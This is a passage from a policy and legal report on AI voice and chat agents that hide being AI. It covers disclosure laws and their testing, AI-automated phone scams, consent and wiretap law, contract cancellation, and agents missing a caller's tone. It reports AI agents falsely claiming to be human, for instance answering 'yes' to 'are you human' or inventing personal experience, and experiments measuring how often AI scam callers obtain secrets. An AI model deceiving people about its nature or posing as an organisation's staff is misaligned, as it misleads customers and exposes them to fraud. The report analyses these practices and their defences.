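2. In some of the contacts, they ask whether they are dealing with a human. They use many different wordings, because *RealityTest* found that wording affected models' answers more than the choice of model did.
3. The regulator then demands the companies' records for those contacts to establish which ones an AI agent handled. Testers can't settle this by ear.
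4. Where the law has a reasonable-person test, the regulator asks the company's recent customers whether they dealt with a person or an AI. It includes customers whom human staff served, so that it can calculate a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate.

An agent may disclose that it is an AI in most calls but not all, so testers may need to make many calls to catch a failure. If it fails to disclose in one call in ten, 29 calls give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If it fails in one call in 100, testers need 299 calls for the same chance, which an AI caller could place cheaply.

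Companies' own records could cover far more conversations than a regulator's test calls. Twilio advises businesses to review their transcripts and count the disclosures. Gomez, whose employer Aissist sells AI agents, recommends logging which disclosure wording was in use during each conversation. A regulator could require both and use its test calls to check them. But a log can show only that the software sent the disclosure, and a customer may still have missed it.

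### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could block state disclosure laws before anyone has tested them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed other federal agencies to look for ways to displace such laws.

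An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. California enacted AB 1609 nine months after the order.

A federal law aimed at AI rules might leave in place general consumer protection laws, which prosecutors have mostly used against AI companies so far. But without AB 1609, a California prosecutor could not rely on a clear duty to disclose and would have to argue in each case that hiding an AI agent is deceptive.

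## Fraud by callers who pose as human staff

A company that hides its AI agent misleads customers about whether they are talking to a human. A criminal who uses an AI agent to pose as a bank's fraud team also misleads them about who is calling. Human callers were running this kind of fraud long before AI could hold a conversation. AI mostly lets criminals make more calls, because software can hold many conversations at once, at any hour and in any language the model speaks well. The companies' agents described earlier already negotiate in Spanish and collect debts in Chinese.

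### Posing as a human and posing as a company

A caller can mislead people about being human, about which organization it represents, or about both. An AI sales agent that really works for the phone company but doesn't disclose that it is an AI misleads customers only about being human. A recorded message that falsely claims to come from the tax office misleads listeners only about who is calling, because they can tell it is a recording.

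A recorded call can be enough to trick people into giving out personal information. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) had an automated system call 3,000 university staff, who did not know about the experiment, and ask for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. The ten versions of the call varied the voice, the accent, the number on the screen, the supposed caller and the story. According to ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), 3.7% of people possibly entered their digits, but the most successful version tricked 10.33%. That version used a synthetic voice and displayed a plausible internal name, "W-2 Administration" (a W-2 is a US tax form), on the phone's screen.

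Tu and colleagues identified this false caller ID as the key factor. The calls took place in 2017 and asked people to press buttons, so few recipients can have thought they were talking to a live person. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a digit, so some of the "victims" may have entered made-up digits.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 240 people played a secretary at an invented company and each took three calls from an AI agent called ViKing. In one call, the agent posed as a colleague or business partner and asked for a fictitious password, Social Security number or direct line to the chief executive. Overall, 52% disclosed the information. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning, and 58%, 38% and 33% in groups given progressively stronger warnings.

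After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if that group includes everyone who withheld the information, at least 81 people must have recognised the AI and still given it the information. That is about two-thirds of those who disclosed it. Some probably exaggerated how quickly they had noticed, and the participants had no real secrets to protect. But recognising the AI didn't stop many of them from believing its story.

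Sounding human seems to help the caller a little. Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to have disclosed the information, though the correlation was only 0.20. Most of the harm seems to come from the false claim to represent the company, which people can also make in live calls or even recordings.

### How many people comply and what a call costs

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and newer experiment, in which 4,100 American adults received a recording or transcript of a call and were asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% when the caller imitated a relative in distress. The odds of compliance with a call about a MasterCard account were about a fifth of those for the relative's call,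 which implies roughly one person in ten. Posing as staff may therefore be less effective than posing as family, at least when people can consider the request calmly.

Listeners judged 70% of the AI voices to be AI, but they also judged more than half of the human voices to be AI. Like the listeners in the smaller scam-clip test, they tended to judge both kinds of voice to be AI and had little ability to tell them apart. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought it was a human or a machine.

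Saying what you would do after hearing a recording is very different from deciding during a live call, so the 16.5% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money. Human impostors also succeed. Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* describes an experiment in which a fictitious government agency contacted 644 people with an average age of 85.6, and 16.4% of them fell for it without scepticism. The similarity to 16.5% is a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things in different age groups.

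The stronger reason to worry about AI is its low cost. ViKing's scam calls cost an average of $0.39 each in 2024, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how strongly the participants had been warned. Real recipients would comply less often, but even at the 3.7% rate in the university experiment, each success would cost only about $10.50.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI calls are already profitable with several voice systems, but they estimate the profit at only $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a criminal would need at least seven months of nonstop calling to recover the cost of development. They estimate that human callers on US wages would lose $27 an hour.

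Comparing AI with US wages also overstates its savings for large scam operations, which don't pay those wages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment-scam centres in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. It also reports about 175 arrests in 2025 from joint operations against fraudulent call centres in India. AI may make more difference to criminals who have no such workforce.

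### What the loss figures count

No official figure here covers AI voices alone. The FBI tags complaints that mention AI in any form, including fake profiles, AI-generated emails and videos of celebrities.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All complaints | All losses | Complaints tagged AI | Losses tagged AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | 574 | $19.5 million |
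| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| All crimes | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

Cases tagged as involving AI account for only about 1% of the losses to fake support desks and fake officials. The true share could be much higher, because a victim who took an AI caller for a person would have no reason to mention AI. But victims may also wrongly suspect AI, or mention it because of a fake document rather than a voice. The report's closest figure for voice fraud is the over $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which callers use cloned voices to imitate relatives, not staff.

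The FTC (2026) received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostors of all kinds in 2025. Fake businesses took nearly $1 billion of that, with fake banks the costliest, and fake government agencies took about $920 million. The FTC does not break these losses down by use of AI, and many of the scams didn't start with a call. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, fraudsters most often made contact by text message, but losses were largest on social media. The FBI and FTC totals can't be added because one victim may report to both.

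A much higher figure comes from Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls. It reports that one in four calls it reviewed in early 2025 contained AI-generated audio. But these calls went to numbers that Hiya keeps to study unwanted calls, so they don't represent ordinary calls or successful frauds. Scammers also use AI to remove their accents, so some of the callers may have been people.

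### AI callers who pose as customers

A criminal can also have an AI agent call a bank and pose as a customer. The clerk who answers has probably never heard the customer speak, so the caller needs the correct account details more than a matching voice. A cloned voice matters more if the bank uses voice recognition to verify customers.

Official figures barely cover fraud by callers who pose as customers. The FBI counted about 4,700 account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but it links them to criminals who posed as the bank's support staff, not as its customers. SIM swapping is a closer match. A criminal gets a phone company to move a customer's number to another device, often by posing as the customer. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping, with losses of $17.4 million. Only 14 of them, with losses of $13,082, were tagged as involving AI.

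That tiny figure is weak evidence that AI callers are rare. The victim of a SIM swap never hears the call to the phone company, so they could hardly report a synthetic voice. Phone companies and banks can better count such calls because they may have recordings.

### Does honest disclosure make fraud easier to spot?

Disclosure laws do not stop criminals, because someone already risking prison for fraud won't worry about a $2,500 penalty for failing to say that the caller is an AI. The FTC's Impersonation Rule of 2024 targets the more harmful deception, pretending to be a business or government agency, and lets the FTC sue for both refunds and penalties. The FTC has brought a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of one year's reported losses to impostors.

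California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in 2025 that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose that they were using bots. It argued that disclosure by everyone else would still teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant.

Suppose 1,000 people each receive a call from a caller who claims to represent their bank. The bank's AI agents make 500 of the calls, its staff make 480, and criminals' AI agents make 20.

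| | Nobody discloses | The bank's agents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with no disclosure | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance that such a call comes from an AI agent | 52% | 4% |
| Chance that such a call is fraudulent | 2% | 4% |

When the bank's AI agents identify themselves as AI, a caller who says nothing about AI is twice as likely to be a criminal, but also twice as likely to be human (96%, up from 48%). Customers who know that AI agents identify themselves may reasonably conclude that this caller is a person. If they trust the caller more as a result, the bank's disclosure has helped the criminal.

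A customer who could hear that an undisclosed caller was an AI would have good reason to hang up. But the hypothetical listener from the first section would suspect 14 of the 20 criminals and 168 of the 480 real staff, so 92% of the suspicions would be wrong.

A criminal could also use an AI caller that discloses it is an AI but lies about working for the bank. "I'm your bank's AI assistant" would sound more normal as more banks used the phrase. Disclosure may make people more aware of AI, as the committee says, but that awareness would not help them check whether a caller really works for their bank.

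### Defences that do not rely on the ear

The harm comes from the caller's false claim to represent an organization, and people can check that claim by calling the organization back on a number they already know. This works against human criminals as well as AI agents. For fake road toll demands, the FTC (2026) advises people to contact the toll agency using a phone number or website they know is real.

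The experimental evidence is indirect but encouraging. Of the 116 people who did not give ViKing the information, 48 deflected the request, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address. It is important to get the phone number from a bank card or statement, not from the caller. ViKing invented a number when one participant asked for it. A web search also carries some risk, because impostors reach people through search results too.

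Calling back also does little harm when the suspicion is wrong. A customer who hangs up on a real member of staff can ring the bank and resume the conversation. This matters more as people lose trust in real voices. The main weakness is that customers have to remember to call back just after hearing that their savings are in danger.

**Caller authentication** lets phone networks check that a caller has the right to use the number displayed. Tu and colleagues recommend it because the false caller ID was so effective in their experiment. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) shows how a false number can make a cloned voice more convincing. Its 14 participants, in pairs of relatives or friends, found a familiar cloned voice highly persuasive when the call appeared to come from a number they trusted. The only immediate defence they saw was a secret codeword.

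American phone networks use an authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN, which can confirm that a caller is entitled to use a number. Criminals can be entitled to use numbers too, so the system helps most against callers who copy a bank's real number and least against those who call from an unfamiliar number and say they are from the bank. Robocalls have become less common, though it's unclear how much of the fall is due to authentication, and the remaining robocallers have adapted to it.

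Delaying or recalling payments can protect customers' money even after they have believed everything the caller said. The best evidence comes from the FBI, which asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to criminals. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. In one case, a couple buying a house had sent $449,000 to a fraudster, and the full amount was still in the receiving account.

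These results probably overstate what banks could recover overall, since 3,900 cases are a tiny fraction of the year's million complaints and the process works best when victims report quickly. They suggest that money often remains recoverable for a while, so a delay before the bank releases it could prevent substantial losses. But banks can't easily recall cryptocurrency, which featured in 36% of the complaints about fake support desks. In about 725 other complaints, victims of fake support desks and fake officials handed cash or gold to couriers and lost $311.8 million.

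A delay also has to give the customer a reason to reconsider. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. Customers who don't suspect fraud might wait out the delay and then pay. A bank would probably do better to use the time to talk to the customer about the payment.

Automatic detection can check whether a caller's voice is synthetic or whether what the caller says matches a scam. A voice detector would miss human criminals and flag every honest company that uses an AI agent, so it becomes less useful as more companies use them. A system that detects requests to move savings to a "safe" account would avoid both problems, but it would have to analyse private calls.

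*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on alerts of the second kind. Participants watched a simulated call from a man claiming to investigate a crime, some with AI alerts and some without, and reported whether they thought it was a scam. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that it might be one, so the experiment is a poor test of whether an alert would work when someone has no suspicion, which is when it would be most useful.

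## Consent to be called, recorded and signed up

Companies that commit no fraud still need their customers' consent. US law generally requires consent before a voice agent calls someone, California requires it before anyone records a confidential conversation, and no sale is valid without it. Customers may give any of these consents while mistaking the agent for a person.

### Calls from an "artificial voice"

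The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a US law from 1991, bans most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented beforehand. Telemarketers need this consent in writing. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The FCC (2024) presented the ruling as a measure against voice-cloning scams, but it also applies to honest companies. The law firm Troutman (2024) quotes a passage that rules out any exception for technology offering "the equivalent of a live agent". According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even if a live person controls the artificial voice during the call.

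Unlike the laws with a reasonable-person test, the TCPA applies whether or not the agent fools anyone. It also gives customers a much stronger right to sue. Even if they lost no money, they can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The invented sales campaign in the section on enforcement earned $20,000 from 10,000 conversations. If the company had made those calls without consent, it could owe at least $5 million.

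The TCPA, however, covers only calls that a company makes, not calls it receives from customers, and it doesn't treat typed messages as a voice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022) describes a case in which the plaintiff argued that a chatbot's texts had a "voice" in a metaphorical sense because they gave the impression of a person talking. The court dismissed the claim.

Customers may also have consented without having AI agents in mind. Someone who agreed to "artificial or prerecorded" calls from a clinic probably expected a recorded reminder, but that wording arguably also covers a voice agent that can hold a conversation.

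### The FCC's proposed disclosure rule

Existing rules require automated callers to identify the business but not the technology. In August 2024, the FCC proposed to change this in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Consent forms would have to mention AI-generated calls, and callers using an AI voice would have to disclose it at the start of every call. The FCC also asked whether consent people had already given should remain valid, and whether they should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones.

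EPIC, a privacy group, supported requiring both explicit consent and disclosure for interactive AI calls. More than two years later, there is no sign that the FCC has adopted the rule.

In late 2026 the FCC took comments on a proposal to loosen the law. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, wanted political callers to be allowed to call mobile phones with AI voices without consent. An FCC spokesperson said there were no plans for an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The request did not cover sales or service calls.

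### How courts treat live AI conversations

Courts do not seem to have ruled yet on a voice agent that holds a live conversation. When they do, they will no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts can interpret the law for themselves.

A company could now argue that its agent's voice isn't "prerecorded", because the software composes each reply during the call. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) describes this argument as plausible but argues that the company would still lose because the law also covers "artificial" voices, and a synthetic voice is artificial in any ordinary sense. TCPAWorld is a blog by lawyers who defend companies in these cases, so they have a strong reason to look for a loophole.

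Courts' freedom to depart from the FCC may do more harm to the written-consent rule. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland rejected that rule in *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com* and held that the "prior express consent" required by the TCPA is enough. If other courts agree, a company could rely on what a customer said in an earlier conversation, which the two sides may remember differently.

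A lawsuit against a Michigan mortgage lender could test how the law applies to AI sales calls. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026) reports that the plaintiff accuses Mortgage One Funding of calling people's mobile phones with a synthetic or prerecorded voice to pitch refinancing. The plaintiff also blames telemarketers who allegedly called on the lender's behalf.

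People's ability to detect AI affects who sues over a call, though not whether the call is legal. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a claim that survived partly because the plaintiff said the speaker's tone, cadence and timing sounded unnatural. Someone who mistakes a voice agent for a person can't make that allegation and probably won't think of suing.

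Once someone suspects a machine, evidence other than how it sounded can support their claim. In the case described in TCPAWorld's *DENIED!* (2026), the court did not require the plaintiff to allege that a message had sounded robotic. The company's website advertised "voicemail drops", software that leaves a recorded message when nobody answers. Many businesses advertise their AI agents just as openly.

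### California's human introduction

California requires a person to speak first on some automatic calls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rule applies to devices that dial numbers and play a prerecorded message. The speaker must use a natural, unrecorded voice to give the purpose of the call and the business's name, address and telephone number. The speaker must then ask whether the person called consents to hear the message, and disclose whether it uses an artificial voice.

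This rule gives people the information and the chance to refuse that the FCC's existing rules don't guarantee. But a company could argue that a voice agent that generates its replies live doesn't play a "prerecorded message". That argument is stronger here than under the TCPA, because California's rule mentions an artificial voice only as a feature of the prerecorded message.

A call that a person introduces might also fall outside the federal ban. *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes a January 2026 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that the TCPA's voice restrictions apply only when a call begins with a prerecorded message, because Congress wanted to spare people from answering the phone to a robot. A company could try the same argument if an employee greets the customer before handing the call to a voice agent.

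### The AI supplier as an eavesdropper

The TCPA doesn't help customers who phone a company and reach a voice agent, so some have sued under wiretap law. Two parts of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 matter most. Section 631 bans a third party from intercepting a conversation in transit without consent. Section 632 bans anyone from recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents.

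A claim under section 631 needs an outsider, because people can't eavesdrop on their own conversations. A voice agent that takes a pizza order doesn't seem to be an outsider, since the customer is talking only to it. The plaintiffs argue that customers mean to talk to the restaurant, and that the company supplying the agent is an outsider that hears everything they say.

California courts have two ways of deciding whether a supplier is a third party to a conversation. WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, explains both in its account of *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the Domino's case mentioned earlier. Under the "extension" approach, a supplier is not a third party if it acts only as the restaurant's tool, much like a tape recorder. Under the "capability" approach, it is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes.

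The court in Taylor's case took the capability approach and refused to dismiss her claims on 11 August 2025. Much of the evidence came from ConverseNow's own website, where the company said that its system learned from millions of live conversations and that caller data helped improve its products and advertisements. ConverseNow also argued that nobody expects a pizza order to be private, which the court called "flippant" because Taylor had given personal and payment details. The court decided only that her allegations, if true, could support a claim.

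The court found that Taylor had adequately alleged a live interception because she and other customers believed they were speaking directly to Domino's when their calls went to ConverseNow. But the claim depends more on who runs the agent than on whether callers mistake it for a human. If Domino's had built its own agent, no outsider would have been involved, and Taylor would probably have had no claim under section 631, even if she had still believed she was talking to a person.

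A newer case tests whether the usual recording notice is enough. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that she objects to what the notice left out. She alleges that SoundHound, which supplied the voice agent, transcribed the call, kept her name and card details to improve its AI models, and shared call data with contractors. On this theory, a customer who agrees to be recorded has not necessarily agreed to everyone who will use the recording.

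### Defences that have succeeded

Companies have won several related cases, though none of the winning defences clearly protects a supplier in the position of ConverseNow or SoundHound.

| Defence | Where it succeeded | How well it might work for a voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the messages in transit | A chat box on the website of Beyond Yoga, a clothing retailer | Poorly, because the agent has to process speech during the call |
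| The company used the tool in the ordinary course of business | AI analysis of calls to a dentist's office | Fairly well under federal law, but it doesn't settle a claim under California law |
| The plaintiff showed no concrete harm | Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Less well if the caller gave card details |

In the Beyond Yoga case, the retailer's expert showed that the supplier couldn't have read the chats in transit because they were encrypted. Inside Class Actions notes that the plaintiff had no admissible evidence against this, partly because her expert had not signed his declaration under penalty of perjury, so a plaintiff who prepared more carefully might have done better.

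A court decided the dental case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, under the federal Wiretap Act in January 2026. Inside Class Actions reports that the exception applied even without the caller's consent. Federal law is also easier on companies because it generally requires only one party's consent, which the business itself can give.

The Google plaintiffs lost in July 2026 because they did not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Bleicher and Landis suggest that Thompson probably sued only under state law to stay in state court, where the rules on harm can be less strict.

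A supplier could avoid much of the risk by not using customers' calls for its own purposes. WSGR Data Advisor recommends either banning that use by contract or telling callers that a third party runs the agent, and warns that some courts might require both. It also advises having the agent announce at the start of the call that it is an AI and is recording. An agent that says only that it is an AI might satisfy the disclosure laws, but callers still wouldn't know who will keep their card details.

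### Can a customer cancel because the seller was a machine?

Courts do not seem to have decided whether concealing an AI seller makes a sale voidable. A voidable contract stands unless the misled customer chooses to cancel it, in which case each side generally returns what it received. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, allows this if:

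1. The seller made a misrepresentation, meaning an assertion that doesn't match the facts.
2. The misrepresentation was either fraudulent or material.
3. It contributed substantially to the customer's decision to agree.
4. The customer was justified in relying on it.

An AI agent that says "Yes, I'm human" is clearly making an assertion. So was Jessica, the phone company's chat agent, when it falsely said "I switched to this plan last year". A human first name is a much weaker example. Silence counts as an assertion only in limited circumstances, such as when the seller knows that the customer is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and fair dealing requires a correction. But actively preventing the customer from learning a fact counts as denying it, and this rule might cover an instruction never to admit being an AI.

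A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the seller knows it is false and means it to win the customer's agreement. It is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or if the seller knows it would probably lead this customer to agree. Under the Restatement, a material misrepresentation can be grounds for the customer to cancel even if the seller made it innocently. This could matter when a company's model generates a false claim to be human without any instruction to do so. California's SB 1001 would probably not reach the company, because the law requires intent, but the customer might still be able to cancel.

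#### Does it matter who is selling?

The best argument that mistaking an AI agent for a human doesn't invalidate a customer's agreement is that customers buy from the company, not the clerk. A phone plan has the same price and terms whoever describes it. Call-centre workers have long used invented names, and few people would expect to cancel a contract because of that. The freight experiment also supports this view, since disclosure didn't reduce the share of drivers interested in a load.

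The lender's experiment is the best evidence on the other side. Disclosing that the seller was a machine cut sales by about four-fifths, so the fact mattered to most buyers. A company that has run such a test also knows how much it matters, which helps to satisfy the second definition of "material". However, a court could reply that those customers were prejudiced against chatbots and that a reasonable person would have judged the loan on its terms.

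An agent's claims about itself can also affect how customers judge the product. Jessica's claim to use the plan is a personal recommendation from someone who doesn't exist. An agent that poses as an experienced mortgage adviser invites even more trust, because the customer may rely on experience the agent doesn't have.

A customer who asks an AI agent "Are you human?", hears "yes" and then buys has the strongest case for cancelling, because the question shows that the answer mattered and the answer was false. The case is weak if the customer never asked and got a fair product from an agent with a human name. Cancelling offers little to someone with a cheap monthly plan, but it could be valuable for a long loan or an insurance policy. The customer has to act within a reasonable time of finding out, so this option doesn't help people who never find out.

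### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can't easily avoid responsibility for an agent's statement by saying that the agent made it on its own. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that ruled out the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

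Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

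The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement about a fare. Moffatt also knew he wasn't chatting with an employee. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a false claim to be human, because the company chose to let the agent speak for it and the customer has even less chance of checking that claim on another page.

His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people for a loss. He had paid more for his flights than he would have if the answer had been true. A customer who buys a fairly priced plan from an AI agent they believed was human usually has no such loss, so cancelling the contract would probably be more useful to them than compensation.

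### What a spoken "yes" means to a voice agent

Customers who mistake a voice agent for a person may also expect it to understand more than their words. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested this ability in four speech-to-speech systems. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Omni Flash), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2).

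Each system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer, and a recruiter looking for volunteers. The caller's words always suggested the routine outcome, but the voice contradicted them in half the runs. For example, the bank customer sounded frightened while saying, "It's fine. Please just let it go through."

Both versions of a call opened with identical words. A language model then wrote the caller's replies without stating the emotion, and a speech synthesiser spoke them in the right tone. Each system handled each version five times. The researchers also tried instructing the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone if the two conflicted.

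| Call | Caller's voice | Agent acted on the voice | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency callback | Crying | 0 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 |
| Bank transfer | Frightened | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Volunteer recruitment | Sarcastic | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

With their basic instructions, the agents approved 19 of the 20 transfers by frightened callers and enrolled all 20 callers who volunteered sarcastically. The recruiter enrolled them even though its basic instructions included listening for whether callers who agreed were actually willing.

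Failure to recognise emotion doesn't explain most of this. When Bartelds and colleagues played the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems reliably recognised the emotion. The fourth, Omni Flash, called both the frightened and the calm customer frightened every time. A text model that saw only the words never judged the speaker distressed or frightened, so those three systems must have picked up something in the voice that they didn't use when they made a decision.

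The added instruction helped at the bank but also caused false alarms: the agents failed to approve four of the 20 transfers requested by calm customers. If one customer in 100 were frightened, about 96% of the calls held up at these rates would be from calm customers. That might be acceptable if staff could clear them quickly.

The experiment used synthetic callers, one situation of each kind and few runs, so the exact rates may not carry over to real calls. It also had no human agents for comparison, and a human recruiter who was bored or had a target to meet might also enroll a sarcastic volunteer. Five listeners recognised the emotion in every marked clip, but they were answering a direct question.

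Tone matters legally because courts generally judge agreement by how a reasonable person would understand someone's words and behaviour, not by what the person secretly meant. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced a farm sale that the seller said was a joke, because he had seemed serious. By the same reasoning, an obviously sarcastic "sign me up" isn't agreement, even if a voice agent records it as agreement.

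This is another reason customers need disclosure. Customers who think a person is listening may reasonably expect sarcasm to work as a refusal, or a frightened voice to prompt a question. If they know the agent is a machine, they can say "no" outright, although a customer under threat may not be free to do so.

Under the Restatement, a customer whom a third party has threatened into a contract can usually cancel it, unless the company acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threats, and has already given something of value or relied on the deal. A human clerk who heard the fear in the customer's voice might have had reason to know. It is unclear whether a company has reason to know if its voice agent could have recognised the fear but was never told to check for it.

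Many voice agents can't detect tone because they use a cascade, in which the language model receives only a transcript of the caller's speech. A sarcastic "yes" and a sincere one look the same in the transcript. Bartelds and colleagues point out that anyone who later checks it will miss the problem for the same reason. A customer who disputes a sale based on that "yes" would need the audio recording.

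## When the customer is represented by an AI agent

When a customer's AI agent phones a business, the receptionist, shop assistant or call-centre worker who answers has to judge whether the caller is human. On a website there may be no employee, only software that tries to recognise AI agents by how they browse. In both cases, the business needs to know whether it is dealing with an AI agent and, if so, whether a real customer has authorised what the agent is doing.

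### Agents that call, browse and buy

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice agent that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant, said "um" and "mm-hmm", and gave the employees no hint that it was a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and within weeks Google was showing reporters a version that introduced itself as an automated booking service. However, Chen and Metz (2019) reported in *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* that people in a call centre placed about a quarter of the calls made through Duplex.

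Customers' agents in late 2026 also shop on websites and answer the phone, and they differ in what they reveal.

| Customer's agent | What it does | What the business learns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | Phones businesses to negotiate bills and make bookings | Staff may not realise that the caller is a machine |
| Comet Assistant, from the AI company Perplexity | Shops in a browser on the customer's own computer | According to Amazon, it looks like an ordinary Chrome browser |
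| Muse, from Meta | Shops on websites for its user | According to Amazon, it does not identify itself |
| Call-screening assistants on mobile phones | Answer unknown callers and ask who is calling and why | A scripted opening usually gives them away |

None of the listening tests described earlier involved employees at work. In the closest, the ViKing scam experiment, participants only played the part of a secretary. Real staff take many calls a day and know how customers usually talk, which should help them recognize an AI caller. But they may not care much whether the caller is human, because a salon mainly needs the customer to turn up for the appointment, and people have always had relatives or assistants book for them.

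Authority to act for the customer matters more when the caller wants to change an account, especially since criminals also use AI agents to pose as customers. Hanging up on every synthetic voice would be a poor solution because it would cut off some people who can't speak and use devices that read out what they type, as well as ordinary customers whose voices staff mistook for synthetic.

Most of the disclosure laws described earlier don't help employees. AB 1609 and the Maine and Utah laws protect consumers who deal with businesses. The EU's Article 50 is broader because it covers anyone who interacts directly with an AI system, so if an agent phoned a restaurant in Lyon, its provider would have to make sure the agent disclosed that it was an AI. If the agent used the restaurant's website instead, there would be no person to inform.

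### When an AI answers a call from an AI

Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, provide a rare measurement of how often two AI agents end up talking to each other. They work for Observe.AI, which runs voice agents, and randomly sampled 1,000 answered calls made by its agents. A person answered 48.1% of them, voicemail 44.6%, an AI system acting for the person called 6.9%, and a company's automated system 0.4%. Excluding voicemail and companies' automated systems, an AI system answered about one call in eight.

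That share applies to one company's calling programme, with its own contact list, calling hours and mix of countries. All 69 AI systems in the sample were call screeners, apparently the same product, so none was conducting business for its owner. The share could change suddenly, because phone makers can switch screening on for many customers at once.

Kumar and colleagues built software to tell the calling agent whether a person or an AI screener had answered. The sound of the voice helped little, but timing helped more, because people pause to think and breathe, while the screeners ran their words together. The timing test caught 77% of the screeners when its threshold was set to mistake 5% of humans for AI, a d′ of about 2.4. The players in Müller and Choong's online game had a d′ of about 0.9.

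The comparison favours the software, which had to recognise only one product. The software also needed at least four words, and only 62 of the 481 people said that many in their first turn. An operator who wanted to avoid detection could easily add pauses.

In a test of the complete system, which also listened for voicemail and menus, the software correctly labelled 16 of 35 screeners. It mistook 18 for voicemail and one for a person. When the software mistakes a screener for voicemail, the calling agent leaves a message and hangs up, even though the screener might have put the call through. The software also labelled 7 of 241 live people as automated. The standard detector in Asterisk, a widely used open-source phone system, did far worse, labelling 66% of the people in a public set of recordings as machines. That detector is set up for people who answer with little more than "Hello?"

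### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent, "Order two bags of our usual dog food for under $60." The agent finds that two bags cost $65, or $52 with a subscription that renews every month at full price, and it chooses the subscription.

| Step | What happens | Does a human consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer states the product, quantity and price limit | Yes, to two bags for under $60 |
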